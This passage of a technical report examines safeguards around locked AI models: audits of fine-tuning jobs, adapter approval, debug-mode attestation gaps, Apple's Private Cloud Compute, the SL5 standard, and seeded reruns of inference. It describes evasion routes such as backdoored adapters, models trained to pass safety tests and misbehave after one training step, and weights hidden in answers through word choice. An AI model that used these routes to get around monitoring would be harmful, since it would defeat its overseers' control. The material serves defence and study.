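| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 62.8 s | 76.1 s | 21% | 48.2 s |
| Qwen3-14B, all weights | 114.9 s | 134.9 s | 17% | 77.5 s |
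| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 45.1 s | 52.5 s | 16% | 34.2 s |
| Qwen3-14B, adapter | 79.7 s | 90.1 s | 13% | 41.1 s |

Overhead in this range seems acceptable for a customer who cares about the result, but checking is slow compared with training. The first job in the table has 32 layers and 128 steps, divided into 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. Checking all of them one after another would take 1.7 hours, though the training took about a minute. Checking seven would take under six minutes, and several environments could share the work. The provider also has to store 146 gigabytes of saved data for this small job.

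Most customers would therefore check a sample. If the provider's cheating affects $k$ blocks and the customer checks a fraction $\pi$ of all blocks, the chance of catching it is roughly

$$P \approx 1 - (1 - \pi)^k$$

The next table gives results for the 8-billion-weight model with the default blocks.

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
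| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20%, chosen at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10%, all where the data enters | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

Skipped training is easy to catch because it affects many blocks, but altered weights are much harder to catch. Someone who changes a few layers at a single step may affect only one block, and the chance of finding it is then the fraction of blocks the customer checks. The 97.8 percent figure makes the audit look a little better than it is, because only 16 of the 128 blocks receive the training data directly, and a customer who uses the whole 10 percent on those apparently checks about 13 of them.

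These probabilities come from counting the blocks each kind of cheating would affect, not from trials against real cheats. Jin and colleagues did test two known ways of planting a backdoor by editing weights, and recomputing the affected blocks showed large discrepancies for both.

AFTUNE doesn't fit hardware-locked weights perfectly, because it trains on ordinary chips outside any protected environment, where the provider can read the weights. A developer with locked weights would run the training program inside the protected environment, and an approved program could sign a record of its own work. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a record might contain: hashes of the data and code, the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times, all tied to a hash of the finished model. Signing a record would probably take less compute than recomputation if the environment is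 large enough for the whole job. AFTUNE would still be useful as a second check that doesn't depend on the isolation of every graphics chip.

### Three jobs on a locked model

Suppose a developer offers fine-tuning of a locked model with AFTUNE, and a hospital orders three passes over 100,000 records. To save money, the developer makes only one pass over half of them, which is a sixth of the work. Checking even a small sample of blocks would almost certainly reveal this.

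Suppose a customer openly orders a fine-tuning job whose training examples teach the model to help with attacks that the terms forbid. If the developer carries out the order exactly, all 128 blocks would pass a check, because AFTUNE compares the training with the order, and here the order itself broke the terms. AFTUNE also reports its results to the customer, who in this case is the offender.

On Wednesday night an employee secretly starts the approved training program on a private file. No customer receives hashes, so nobody has a block to check. The attestation is correct because the program is approved. The best evidence is probably the key service's log, which would show a training program requesting the key when the developer had no declared job. Somebody would have to compare the log with the list of declared jobs to notice this.

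| Event | AFTUNE | Data review | Tests of the new model | Approval before loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared job, done wrongly | Likely to find it | No help if the ordered data is fine | May find poor quality but miss a backdoor | Works if approval requires the audit |
| Declared job, forbidden data | Passes it | Finds obvious cases | Find some of the others | Keeps a rejected model out of use |
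| Undeclared job | Has nothing to check | Has nothing to review | Never happen | Keeps the new model out of use |

AFTUNE can still help with forbidden data if an independent reviewer uses it. Without a link between data and model, a dishonest developer could show the reviewer a harmless file and train on another. With AFTUNE, the reviewer could hash the file and check that the developer trained the model on it. Data review and training verification depend on each other, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data".

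### Reviewing the data and testing the result

Providers have for some time both reviewed training data and tested the fine-tuned model. Microsoft's older guide, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, describes a filter that checks the training file for hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content before the job starts. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the model, and Microsoft refuses to deploy it if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories of harm and blocks those that fail.

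Microsoft's evaluation keeps only the verdict, not the training data. This protects customers' privacy, but an investigator who later suspects a model would learn only that it passed. If Microsoft also kept a hash of the training file, the investigator could at least check whether a file found elsewhere was the one used to train the model.

Reading training examples one by one isn't enough, because a file can be harmful as a whole even if no single example is. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent to investigate fine-tuning jobs before the new model went into use. They tested it on eight harmful jobs of this kind, which basic content filters missed, and five harmless ones. The agent caught 23.1 percent of the harmful jobs with access only to the training data, 19.4 percent with only a standard safety test of the model,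 and 56.2 percent with the data, the old and new models and several other tools. In each case, the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of harmless jobs.

That 1 percent threshold rests on little data. The harmless jobs went through only 100 audits with each set of tools, so 1 percent is a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the agent with the most tools caught 6.2 percent, while one with fewer tools caught 45.3 percent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and a newer model would probably do better.

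Even at the better rate, somebody has to review the alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are harmful. The agent would flag about six of the ten, along with 100 harmless jobs. Spending an hour of human review on each alarm seems reasonable for a dangerous model, but it wouldn't catch the four harmful jobs the agent missed.

Careful testing of the base model doesn't remove the need to test the new one. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no amount of questioning a model can guarantee how it will behave after further training. Their proof uses the fact that different weights can give identical answers. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are two successive matrices in a model and $M$ is any invertible matrix, then for every input $x$

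$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)\,x$$

A tester who sees only answers can't tell the left side from the right. But training changes each matrix separately, so the same training step can affect the two versions differently. Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard safety tests and then misbehaved after one training step on harmless data. They deliberately trained the models to do this, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't show that it is common. Even so, the result is a good reason to test every new version, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends for any fine-tuned model or updated adapter.

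The tests should also cover more than the customer's intended task. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that good performance on that task doesn't show that the safeguards survived. Training on a narrow subject can cause misbehavior on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore tests models outside their training subject and compares them with models fine-tuned on harmless data. For a hospital's model, this would mean asking about weapons and fraud as well as medicine.

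The hospital may not want the provider to read its patients' records. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a method in which a provider commits to the data and the weights and then gives auditors mathematical proofs about them without revealing either. Such proofs still take a great deal of computation for large models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that can add 15 minutes to the time needed to produce a single token. It might be more practical to run the review program inside a trusted execution environment, where it would read the records and release only a signed verdict and a hash of the file.

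### Approval before an adapter may load

Neither data review nor testing would affect Wednesday's secret job, since the employee submitted nothing. But the employee still has to run the new model somewhere, and the developer can control that. Let $a$ be an adapter, $w$ the base weights and $\sigma$ an approver's signature. The approved serving stack would follow the rule

$$\text{load } a \iff \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } \big(h(a),\, h(w)\big)$$

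The approver signs only if the data has passed review, the adapted model has passed its tests, and a signed record or an audit like AFTUNE ties the reviewed data to the adapter. The approver could also inspect the adapter's weights. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) mentions PEFTGuard, a tool that looks for malicious changes in adapters.

The signature covers the base weights because the tests apply only to this adapter on this model. The approver should test and sign again after any update to the base model, and should do the same for each combination of adapters, since two adapters that are each harmless might be harmful together. According to the *Lifecycle* survey, there is no reliable way to certify that a model stays safe after someone merges adapters into it.

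As with the two-signature rule for prompts, the key service can refuse servers that skip this check. For full fine-tuning, which produces a complete new set of weights, the lock can enforce approval directly. The training program encrypts the new weights with a new key before they leave the protected environment. The key service withholds that key until the approver has signed, so without a signature the employee would have a file that no server could run.

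Unfinished versions need the same treatment. A training job usually saves the model several times, and OpenAI lets customers use the versions from the last three passes through the data. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and deploy the model as it stands, but only after a safety evaluation.

The training environment is harder to control. In one setup Microsoft describes, data scientists can query a newly trained model in a separate training hub before it has passed the checks for general use. They need this access to find mistakes, but someone who wants only 40 forbidden answers could get them there without ever asking for approval. The developer could limit the hub to the approver's tests, but that would make ordinary research much slower. A reasonable compromise would be to let researchers ask their own questions but record every prompt and answer in a log they can't edit.

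## Maintenance and debug access: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the SL5 Standard

When a server running a locked model breaks down, the engineers repairing it may need to inspect the system. Filters, usage logs and signature checks depend on the approved software running as its owner intended. An engineer with enough access can change that software while it runs, and the attestation from startup would still look correct.

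### Why engineers need to look inside

A program that crashes can leave a crash report, which may include a memory dump (a copy of whatever was in memory). On a model server, that could include decrypted weights and users' prompts. Engineers also profile programs, measuring which parts take the most time, to make them faster. Profiling relies on performance counters, which tally events inside a chip, and someone who studies the counts may be able to infer the data the chip is working on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both memory dumps and performance counters could let someone get around an AI chip's isolation.

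Emergency repairs are riskier because nobody knows in advance what the engineer will have to do. Administrators often have "break-glass" access, a login with very broad permissions for use in an outage. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of its AI servers, explains that this access is very hard to limit while someone is using it. An administrator hurrying to back up a failing server could accidentally copy users' data, and criminals try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access.

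Someone with this access could also turn off a running model's filter, replace its system prompt or send it questions that never reach the usage log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's commentary on Apple's design, mentions an attack the firm developed that swaps a model's weights while the model is loading. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that administrators who can't log in to a machine may still be able to duplicate or reconfigure it through the cloud's management interface.

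### Production and debug settings

Vendors of confidential computing usually offer a production mode and a debug mode. Google's Confidential Space, for example, runs a program on a protected virtual machine whose operator isn't supposed to see the data. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes a production version of the underlying system that locks the operator out, and a debug version meant only for test data. The debug version lets the operator log in remotely with full control and keeps the machine on after the program finishes.

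NVIDIA's H100 chip has three modes. The first turns confidential computing off. The second turns on all the protections and disables the performance counters. The third, DevTools, follows the same workflow as the second but turns the protections off and the counters on, so that engineers can profile their code realistically. A program may therefore seem to run normally on a chip that isn't protecting it.

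| System | Production setting | Debug setting | What the attestation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Confidential Space | Operator locked out | Operator has full control | Whether the version is production or debug |
| NVIDIA H100 | Protections on, counters off | Protections off, counters on | DevTools mode, if it is on |
| Intel TDX, which isolates virtual machines | Host can't read the machine's memory | Host can inspect it | Whether debug mode is on |

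The attestation shows the debug setting in all three systems. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, the production value means that debugging has been off since the machine started, which is more useful than knowing only that it was off when the machine produced the report. Phala, a confidential-computing company, includes the debug setting in its list of what to check when verifying an Intel TDX report.

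### A verifier that skips the check

The verifier still has to check that field. Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine Confidential Space, and the resulting report, *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), shows what could happen if the verifier doesn't. In the setup they studied, an Intel service checks the machine's attestation and issues an access token. Amazon's cloud then releases confidential data to a program if its token satisfies a policy written by the program's author.

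Someone writing a policy might require the right program but forget to require the production version of the system underneath it. A debug machine running the right program would then satisfy the policy, and its operator could log in, copy the token and use it to get the data. Pey and colleagues wrote that "no existing control mitigates this threat." They found no major vulnerabilities in the design. Google's documentation did describe the check for the production version, but they worried that readers might not realize how important it was.

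The same mistake is possible with locked weights if the debug setting has its own field and isn't part of the measurement $m$. Let $d$ be that field. The key-release rule then needs another condition:

$$\text{release the key} \iff \text{valid}(s), \quad m \in A \ \text{ and } \ d = \text{production}$$

Suppose a production server and a debug server start the same approved program. Their signatures are valid and their measurements match, so a key service that does not check $d$ sends the key to both. The debug server's operator could then misuse the model and probably copy the weights.

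This mistake is easy to miss because every production server gets its key and nobody sees an error message. The developer would notice it only by deliberately starting a debug server and checking whether the key service refuses it, so this test should probably be routine after every policy change.

A production system can also be too old to be safe. Google labels production versions by how long it supports them and doesn't give debug versions these labels. A policy that requires the "stable" label therefore excludes debug machines and limits the system's age. The age limit is loose for now, because Google supports a stable version for about six months but will not start removing the label from unsupported versions until April 1, 2027.

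Engineers can do much of their work without production data. Google Cloud suggests finding faults on a debug machine and then switching to production, where the engineer can still see the program's error codes and any messages it sends to a log. Monitoring the program's memory use requires the consent of both its author and the operator. For a locked model, the key service could give debug machines only the key to a harmless test model. Random weights would often be enough for profiling, since a model's speed depends mostly on its size and structure. They wouldn't help with a fault that appears only when the real model answers a particular prompt.

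### How Apple removed the emergency login

Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's phone or computer. Apple built it to protect users' data, including from Apple's own staff, so it left out the tools administrators normally rely on. The servers have no remote login or interactive debugger, and Apple can't put them into developer mode. Staff can't get around these limits even during a serious outage.

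The servers also block new software while they are running. Apple signs a list of all the code a server may run, called a software allowlist, and a security chip loads the list at startup so that nobody can change it afterward. This would stop an intruder or a dishonest engineer from adding a program that sends prompts around the filter, unless they found a flaw in the approved code.

Private Cloud Compute servers have no general-purpose log. Only messages that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server, which rules out the common practice of recording everything during a fault and examining it later. The server deletes each request after answering it. The security chip also makes new random encryption keys for the server's data storage at every restart, so anything still stored there becomes unreadable.

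These limits still allow some management of a running server. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured a 2026 contents list for Apple's security guide. The list includes settings that can change while a server runs and "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities". A developer who copied the design for a dangerous model would have to keep the system prompt and the filter out of the changeable settings, or require two signatures for each change. Otherwise someone could repeat the Grok incident even on a server that allows no logins.

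In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, where it runs on NVIDIA and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the ban on privileged access still applies there and covers all the software on the machine, including software outside the protected environment. Apple also keeps a permanent list of the hardware in use, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. A signing key stolen from one vendor would therefore not be enough to fake a server. Apple introduced these protections gradually during a preview that summer, so the first servers may not have had all of them.

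### What outsiders can verify

Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's attestation against a public log of software that Apple has released. It encrypts the request so that only servers running software in the log can read it. Anyone can read the log, and Apple can add entries but can't remove one without outsiders noticing. If Apple wanted to run a version that copied users' requests, it would have to add that version to the log, where researchers could find it, or users' devices would refuse to use it.

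Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how those researchers can download each release, run it in a simulated server on their own Mac, and change it to see how it behaves. They can also read the source code of some important parts, including the program that filters outgoing logs. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run code that doesn't appear in a server's attestation, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes full control.

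The researchers may be slow to catch a bad release. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or once an update is available if that is sooner, so a release could be in use for weeks before an outsider can examine it. Outsiders also can't inspect the physical servers. Apple publishes audit reports every three months on how it prepares servers for service, but these contain management's own assertion that its controls worked, and they don't cover what users ask the models.

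Trail of Bits called Apple's design far better than many others. Its main weakness, for anyone who doesn't trust Apple, is that Apple both approves the software and runs the service. The public log makes it hard for Apple to approve software secretly, but it doesn't prevent Apple from approving harmful software openly. A public log would still be valuable for locked models, because an executive who wanted a server without a filter would have to leave a permanent public entry for it. AI developers may not want to publish their serving stacks, but they could publish the hashes and let an independent auditor examine the code.

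### A service that forgets its users

Misuse would be hard to investigate on Private Cloud Compute. Requests arrive through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address. Each request carries a single-use credential that proves it is legitimate but doesn't identify the user. The service deletes each request after answering it. If the colleague who asked at 9:20 how to break into a competitor's network had used a service like this, investigators would find no name, network address or prompt.

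Even a customer's own administrators can't see what employees do with Private Cloud Compute. SimpleMDM, which makes software for managing companies' Apple devices, complains that administrators can't track or report on the use of the service, or feed its activity into their security systems. It still calls the design a "huge privacy win", which is fair, since there is no log of employees' activity to leak.

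Apple could still refuse dangerous requests, because a filter on the server can read a prompt without storing it. But the filter would have trouble catching someone who splits a forbidden project into 40 harmless-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations, since detecting that requires a record that links the questions. Apple would also struggle to ban a repeat offender whose requests don't identify them.

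Operators can choose something between keeping everything and keeping nothing.

| What the operator keeps | What an investigator could learn | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Number of requests per account | Unusually heavy use | Small |
| A hash of each prompt | Whether a prompt found elsewhere went to this model | Moderate, because anyone with the hashes can test guesses |
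| Encrypted copies of flagged requests | What the filter noticed | Falls mostly on flagged users, some of them innocent |
| Every prompt and answer | Nearly everything | Large |

Keeping only the flagged requests seems reasonable for most services. If a service answers 10 million requests a day and the filter flags one in a thousand, the operator keeps 10,000 and discards the rest. The operator could require two people to agree before anyone reads a kept request. But it would also discard the stranger's 9:30 request, which used a stolen credential but looked innocent.

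For a model that could help with a serious attack, full logging is probably worth the loss of privacy. Apple's methods would be useful for this too, because an allowlist that guarantees a server keeps no prompts could also be used to guarantee that it keeps all of them. Users could check the public log to see which applies before they send a prompt.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

Most of Apple's effort went into keeping its staff away from users' data. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on keeping the most capable states away from the weights. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, that covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main use to be inside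 an AI company that is close to automating its own research, which makes misuse by insiders especially relevant.

The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Each enclave is inside a larger secure network with no connection to the internet. Staff may train, fine-tune, run and study the model in an enclave, but only with software the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. AI models can run experimental code in the larger network, away from the weights.

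Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open, since it depends on the size of the model. Suppose a model fills 2 terabytes and the developer wants copying it to take at least three years. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the limit is

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{3 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 21{,}000 \ \text{bytes a second}$$

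This is an excellent defense against theft because it works even if nobody notices the thief, but it does almost nothing to prevent misuse. Forty 1,000-word answers take up about 240,000 bytes, so they would leave the enclave in 11 seconds.

The limit could also hinder ordinary work. At four bytes per token, it allows about 5,000 tokens a second, enough for 100 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. A developer who does this should monitor the reasoning inside the enclave before removing it.

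The personnel rules in the draft SL5 Standard do more to prevent misuse. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with closer vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Two people must approve important operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the highest level. Two authorized people must be present in the secure areas at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

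| Requirement | Against theft | Against in-place misuse | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated weight enclaves | Strong | Keeps outsiders away, but not staff | Whether training across several sites is practical |
| Authorized software only | Strong | Stops unapproved programs, but not forbidden prompts to approved ones | Whether chips can stop harmful combinations of approved operations |
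| Limit on outbound data | Very strong | Almost none | The limit itself |
| Vetting and two-person approval | Helps | Helps, except during approved work | Whether private companies can vet well enough |
| Attestation with tamper-evident logs | Helps | Shows which software ran, but not why | Whether suitable AI chips will exist in time |
| Screening of incoming data | Helps a little | Catches some attempts to manipulate the model | Whether screening can resist a skilled attacker |

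These are all requirements, and the draft reports no test of a complete system. Governments already use some of the measures, such as guarded rooms and two-person rules. Others depend on hardware that companies can't yet buy. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on a protected environment on the main processor, and vendors generally don't claim that their hardware can withstand physical attacks.

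The screening is the only technical measure in the table that checks the model's inputs, and it checks for poisoned data and tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. An employee with a helpful-only model doesn't need such tricks, so the company would also need to log prompts and have somebody read the log.

### Opening a machine in an emergency

Apple allows no emergency access to its Private Cloud Compute servers. Staff can restart a faulty server, replace it or install a newly published release. This works well because the server holds nothing that needs to be saved. By contrast, restarting a cluster in the middle of a training run could lose hours of work, though saving copies regularly limits the loss.

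Thiergart and colleagues don't set out a procedure for emergencies or require a company to withdraw the keys before a repair. Their two-person rules would still apply. The draft repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider the risk of such rules when people need to act immediately. Getting help could be slow because the secure areas ban video calls and outside network connections. A chip vendor's engineer would have to travel to the site and work with an escort.

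If a server with a locked model starts giving garbled answers, for example, a safer procedure would be to withdraw the key before anyone opens the machine.

| Time | Step | Who approves it | Can the machine use the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:05 | Tell the key service to refuse this machine, then shut it down | One engineer on call | No |
| 2:15 | Restart it in debug mode with a test model | The same engineer | No |
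| 3:30 | Sign the repaired software and add its measurement to the approved list | Two people, one from another team | No |
| 3:45 | Lift the block, then restart in production mode | The same two people | Not yet |
| 3:50 | Check a new attestation, including the debug field | The key service, automatically | Yes, if it passes |

The engineer has to shut the machine down before opening it, because otherwise the decrypted weights would still be in its memory. Blocking the key alone isn't enough, since that affects only the next start. If the old software had a security flaw, the two approvers should take its measurement off the list.

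This procedure also makes it pointless to stage an emergency. A dishonest engineer who crashed a server on purpose to get a debug session with the real model would get only a test model.

Some hardware already forces a full restart. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the company's driver tracks whether the system has passed attestation. If someone clears that status afterward, the driver won't load until they reset the whole virtual machine. This is inconvenient during an outage, but it prevents a partly repaired machine from returning to service unchecked.

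The hardest faults to diagnose appear only with the real weights and a particular prompt. The server could encrypt its crash report so that only an approved analysis program in another protected environment could open it. That program would show engineers the error but not the weights. If this failed, two people might have to examine the live model together on a machine with no network connection, and send a record of every command to a log that neither controls. They would have nearly complete power over the model while they worked, so these sessions should be rare, and someone who wasn't there should read the record the next day.

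## Recomputing outputs to check what a server ran

An attestation identifies the software a server started with, but an intruder or a hurried repair can change what the server does afterward. Some of those changes affect the server's answers. If the operator saves each prompt, its answer and the random numbers used to generate it, someone with the same model can rerun the request later and check whether the answer matches.

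*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a check like this for catching weight theft. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example through the choice of synonyms, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. The check is designed to detect this hidden data, but it can also catch some in-place misuse, because a server that secretly runs a different model will usually give different answers.

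### How a seed makes an answer repeatable

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving stack picks one partly at random. The randomness comes from a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a series of random-looking numbers. Anyone with the seed can produce the same series.

In one common method, the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. Let $\ell_i$ be the score of token $i$, $g_i$ the random number that the seed gives it, and $T$ the temperature, a setting for how much chance matters. The server picks

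$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

A verifier who has the declared model, the prompt and the seed can calculate every term. If the arithmetic were exact, the verifier would always get the same token as the server.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 1,000 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the second 0.4 is rounded away too. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Graphics chips add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests being processed together, which changes from moment to moment.

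The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding can change which total is higher if "big" has 7.31 and "large" has 7.30, but not if "large" has 2.10. But one changed token can change all the text after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different answers.

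The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the model together and works out, at each position, which token the model would have produced with the same seed, given the logged text so far. Because each position is checked against the logged text, an early mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. This is also typically three to ten times faster per token than generating a new answer, because the model processes all the positions at once. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

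### Scoring the tokens that don't match

Rinberg and colleagues score each logged token by how easily rounding could explain it. Let $\hat{\ell}_i$ be the verifier's own score for token $i$, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be a small random error that stands for rounding. The score of the logged token $t^*$ is the probability that it would have won:

$$S(t^*) = \Pr\Big[\, t^* = \arg\max_i \,(\hat{\ell}_i + T g_i + \varepsilon_i) \Big]$$

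When the rerun picks a different token from the server's, the server's token still scores fairly high if the margin was narrow, but near zero if it was wide. The verifier flags any token that scores below a threshold, which it sets beforehand by scoring honestly generated answers.

On the largest model tested, this score gave about 0.1 percent of honestly chosen tokens the worst possible result. The verifier therefore also ranks tokens by the model's raw scores, before applying the random numbers. In the main results, a token with a low first score counts as only suspicious if it ranks roughly in the top eight, and as dangerous if it ranks lower.

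### The assumed attacker and the measured results

The attacker in this design controls the inference server completely and can rewrite any answer. Accomplices outside can send any prompt. But the attacker can't alter the verifier or the log, can't predict which answers the verifier will choose, and has no other way to send data out. (The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its threat model lets outside attackers choose them, but an appendix rules this out. The appendix seems right, since an attacker could otherwise try seeds until one produced the answer they wanted.)

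Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many different tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position, but didn't stage any thefts. If the verifier would accept four tokens, the attacker's choice among them can carry at most two bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, these choices could carry under 0.5 percent of what an attacker could send if nobody checked, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200.

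That is less reassuring for a very large data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, convert the 0.5 percent to about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the attacker can send

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{7} \ \text{bits a second}$$

At that rate, an attacker could copy out a 1-terabyte model in under three days, but only if they controlled every answer and the chips ran at full capacity.

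The false-alarm rate is unclear. The abstract puts it below $10^{-2}$, or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$ percent, a hundred times lower. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. The rate applies to each token, so an honest 500-token answer would contain at least one false alarm about 5 percent of the time at the lower rate and more than 99 percent of the time at the higher one. At either rate, the verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens before accusing anyone, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each operator.

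### Reruns that match to the last bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that an operator can avoid most of the numerical noise. Cankaya ran ordinary serving software on NVIDIA chips and got identical results whenever the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the chips divided the work, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch stayed the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the same chips.

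*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of what to record, including text cached from earlier requests, and warns that a rerun may still differ. Another approach is to make the server's outputs repeatable. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates tokens at full speed, checks them in a consistent way and goes back when it finds a mismatch. *Vosti* (2026) explains that fixing the arithmetic alone isn't enough, because the results will still differ if the software that schedules requests supplies different inputs.

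Exact reruns would prevent an attacker from passing off changes in the output as rounding noise. They would also make the check much more sensitive if the operator recorded a hash of the model's internal numbers with each answer, because even a small change to the weights would normally change the hash.

### How many answers to check

Suppose the verifier audits a share $p$ of all answers and $k$ answers are false, meaning that the declared model didn't produce them. If the verifier picks each answer independently and always recognizes a false one, it misses all $k$ with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

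$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 300$ false answers, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. With 40 false answers it is 33 percent, and with one it is 1 percent. Sampling therefore works well against a server that gives many false answers but poorly against someone who needs only a few dangerous ones. The sampled checks of a training job in AFTUNE follow the same formula.

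The number of answers audited matters more than the share audited. Cankaya calculates that if one answer in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random audits have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false answer, whether the server gave a million answers or a billion.

Both assumptions can fail. An attacker who can predict the audits will answer honestly during them, so the verifier should draw the sample only after the operator has committed to the log. The verifier may also miss some false answers. If it recognizes only half of those it examines, the effective sampling rate falls to 0.5 percent, and the chance of detection falls from 95 to 78 percent.

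False alarms make detection harder. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would audit 100,000 of them at $p = 1\%$. If each has 500 tokens, even the lower false-alarm rate produces about 5,000 false flags a day. About three of the 300 false answers would be audited, and the verifier could find them only if they contained many more flagged tokens than honest answers do, or much worse ones.

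### A substituted model

If an intruder replaces the declared model with one that takes less compute to run, mismatches accumulate as the verifier reruns the logged answers on the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues could tell a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands. Substitution is a problem in commercial services. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models gave answers that didn't fit the official weights.

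An intruder who wants to misuse the model might instead install a helpful-only version of it. The two versions may answer harmless questions almost identically. On a forbidden question, the declared model would probably begin with a refusal, while the logged answer begins with help, so the first few tokens should score very badly. The rest might score well, because the verifier feeds in the logged text and the declared model may continue in the same way after a helpful opening. An average over 500 tokens could hide the difference, so the verifier should also look at the worst few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large mismatches helped detect occasional faults.

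### A secretly fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model is harder to detect because its weights may be very close to the declared ones. Neither of the two 2025 papers on seeded reruns tested one. The closest evidence is from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which tracked changes in the probabilities a model gives to its first token after a one-letter prompt. On models with up to 8 billion weights, this could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Adapters were hard to detect with every method the paper tested, and they are also the easiest change to attach and remove.

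A verifier with the original weights has better evidence than Chauvin and colleagues had, and bit-exact reruns should reveal any adapter that changes the internal numbers. But the verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the declared model. If the operator declares the fine-tuned version as the official one, every rerun will match, and only the earlier checks on the training job and the adapter can show that nobody approved it.

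### A forbidden request, answered faithfully

In the first section's example, a logged-in employee asks at 9:20 how to break into a competitor's network. Suppose the model answers and the server records everything correctly. The verifier reruns the request with the same weights, system prompt $u$, prompt $x$ and seed $r$. If $F$ denotes the whole process of writing an answer, including the random choices, the check is whether the logged answer $y$ satisfies

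$$y = F_w(u, x, r)$$

When someone misuses a model on the hardware it is locked to, the recomputed output still matches the server's, so the answer passes. A rerun can show that the server computed the answer correctly, but it doesn't check permission or purpose, so it can't show whether anyone should have asked the question. Auditing every answer wouldn't change this. Cankaya and colleagues therefore make the rerun one level of their verification scheme and the review of legal compliance another.

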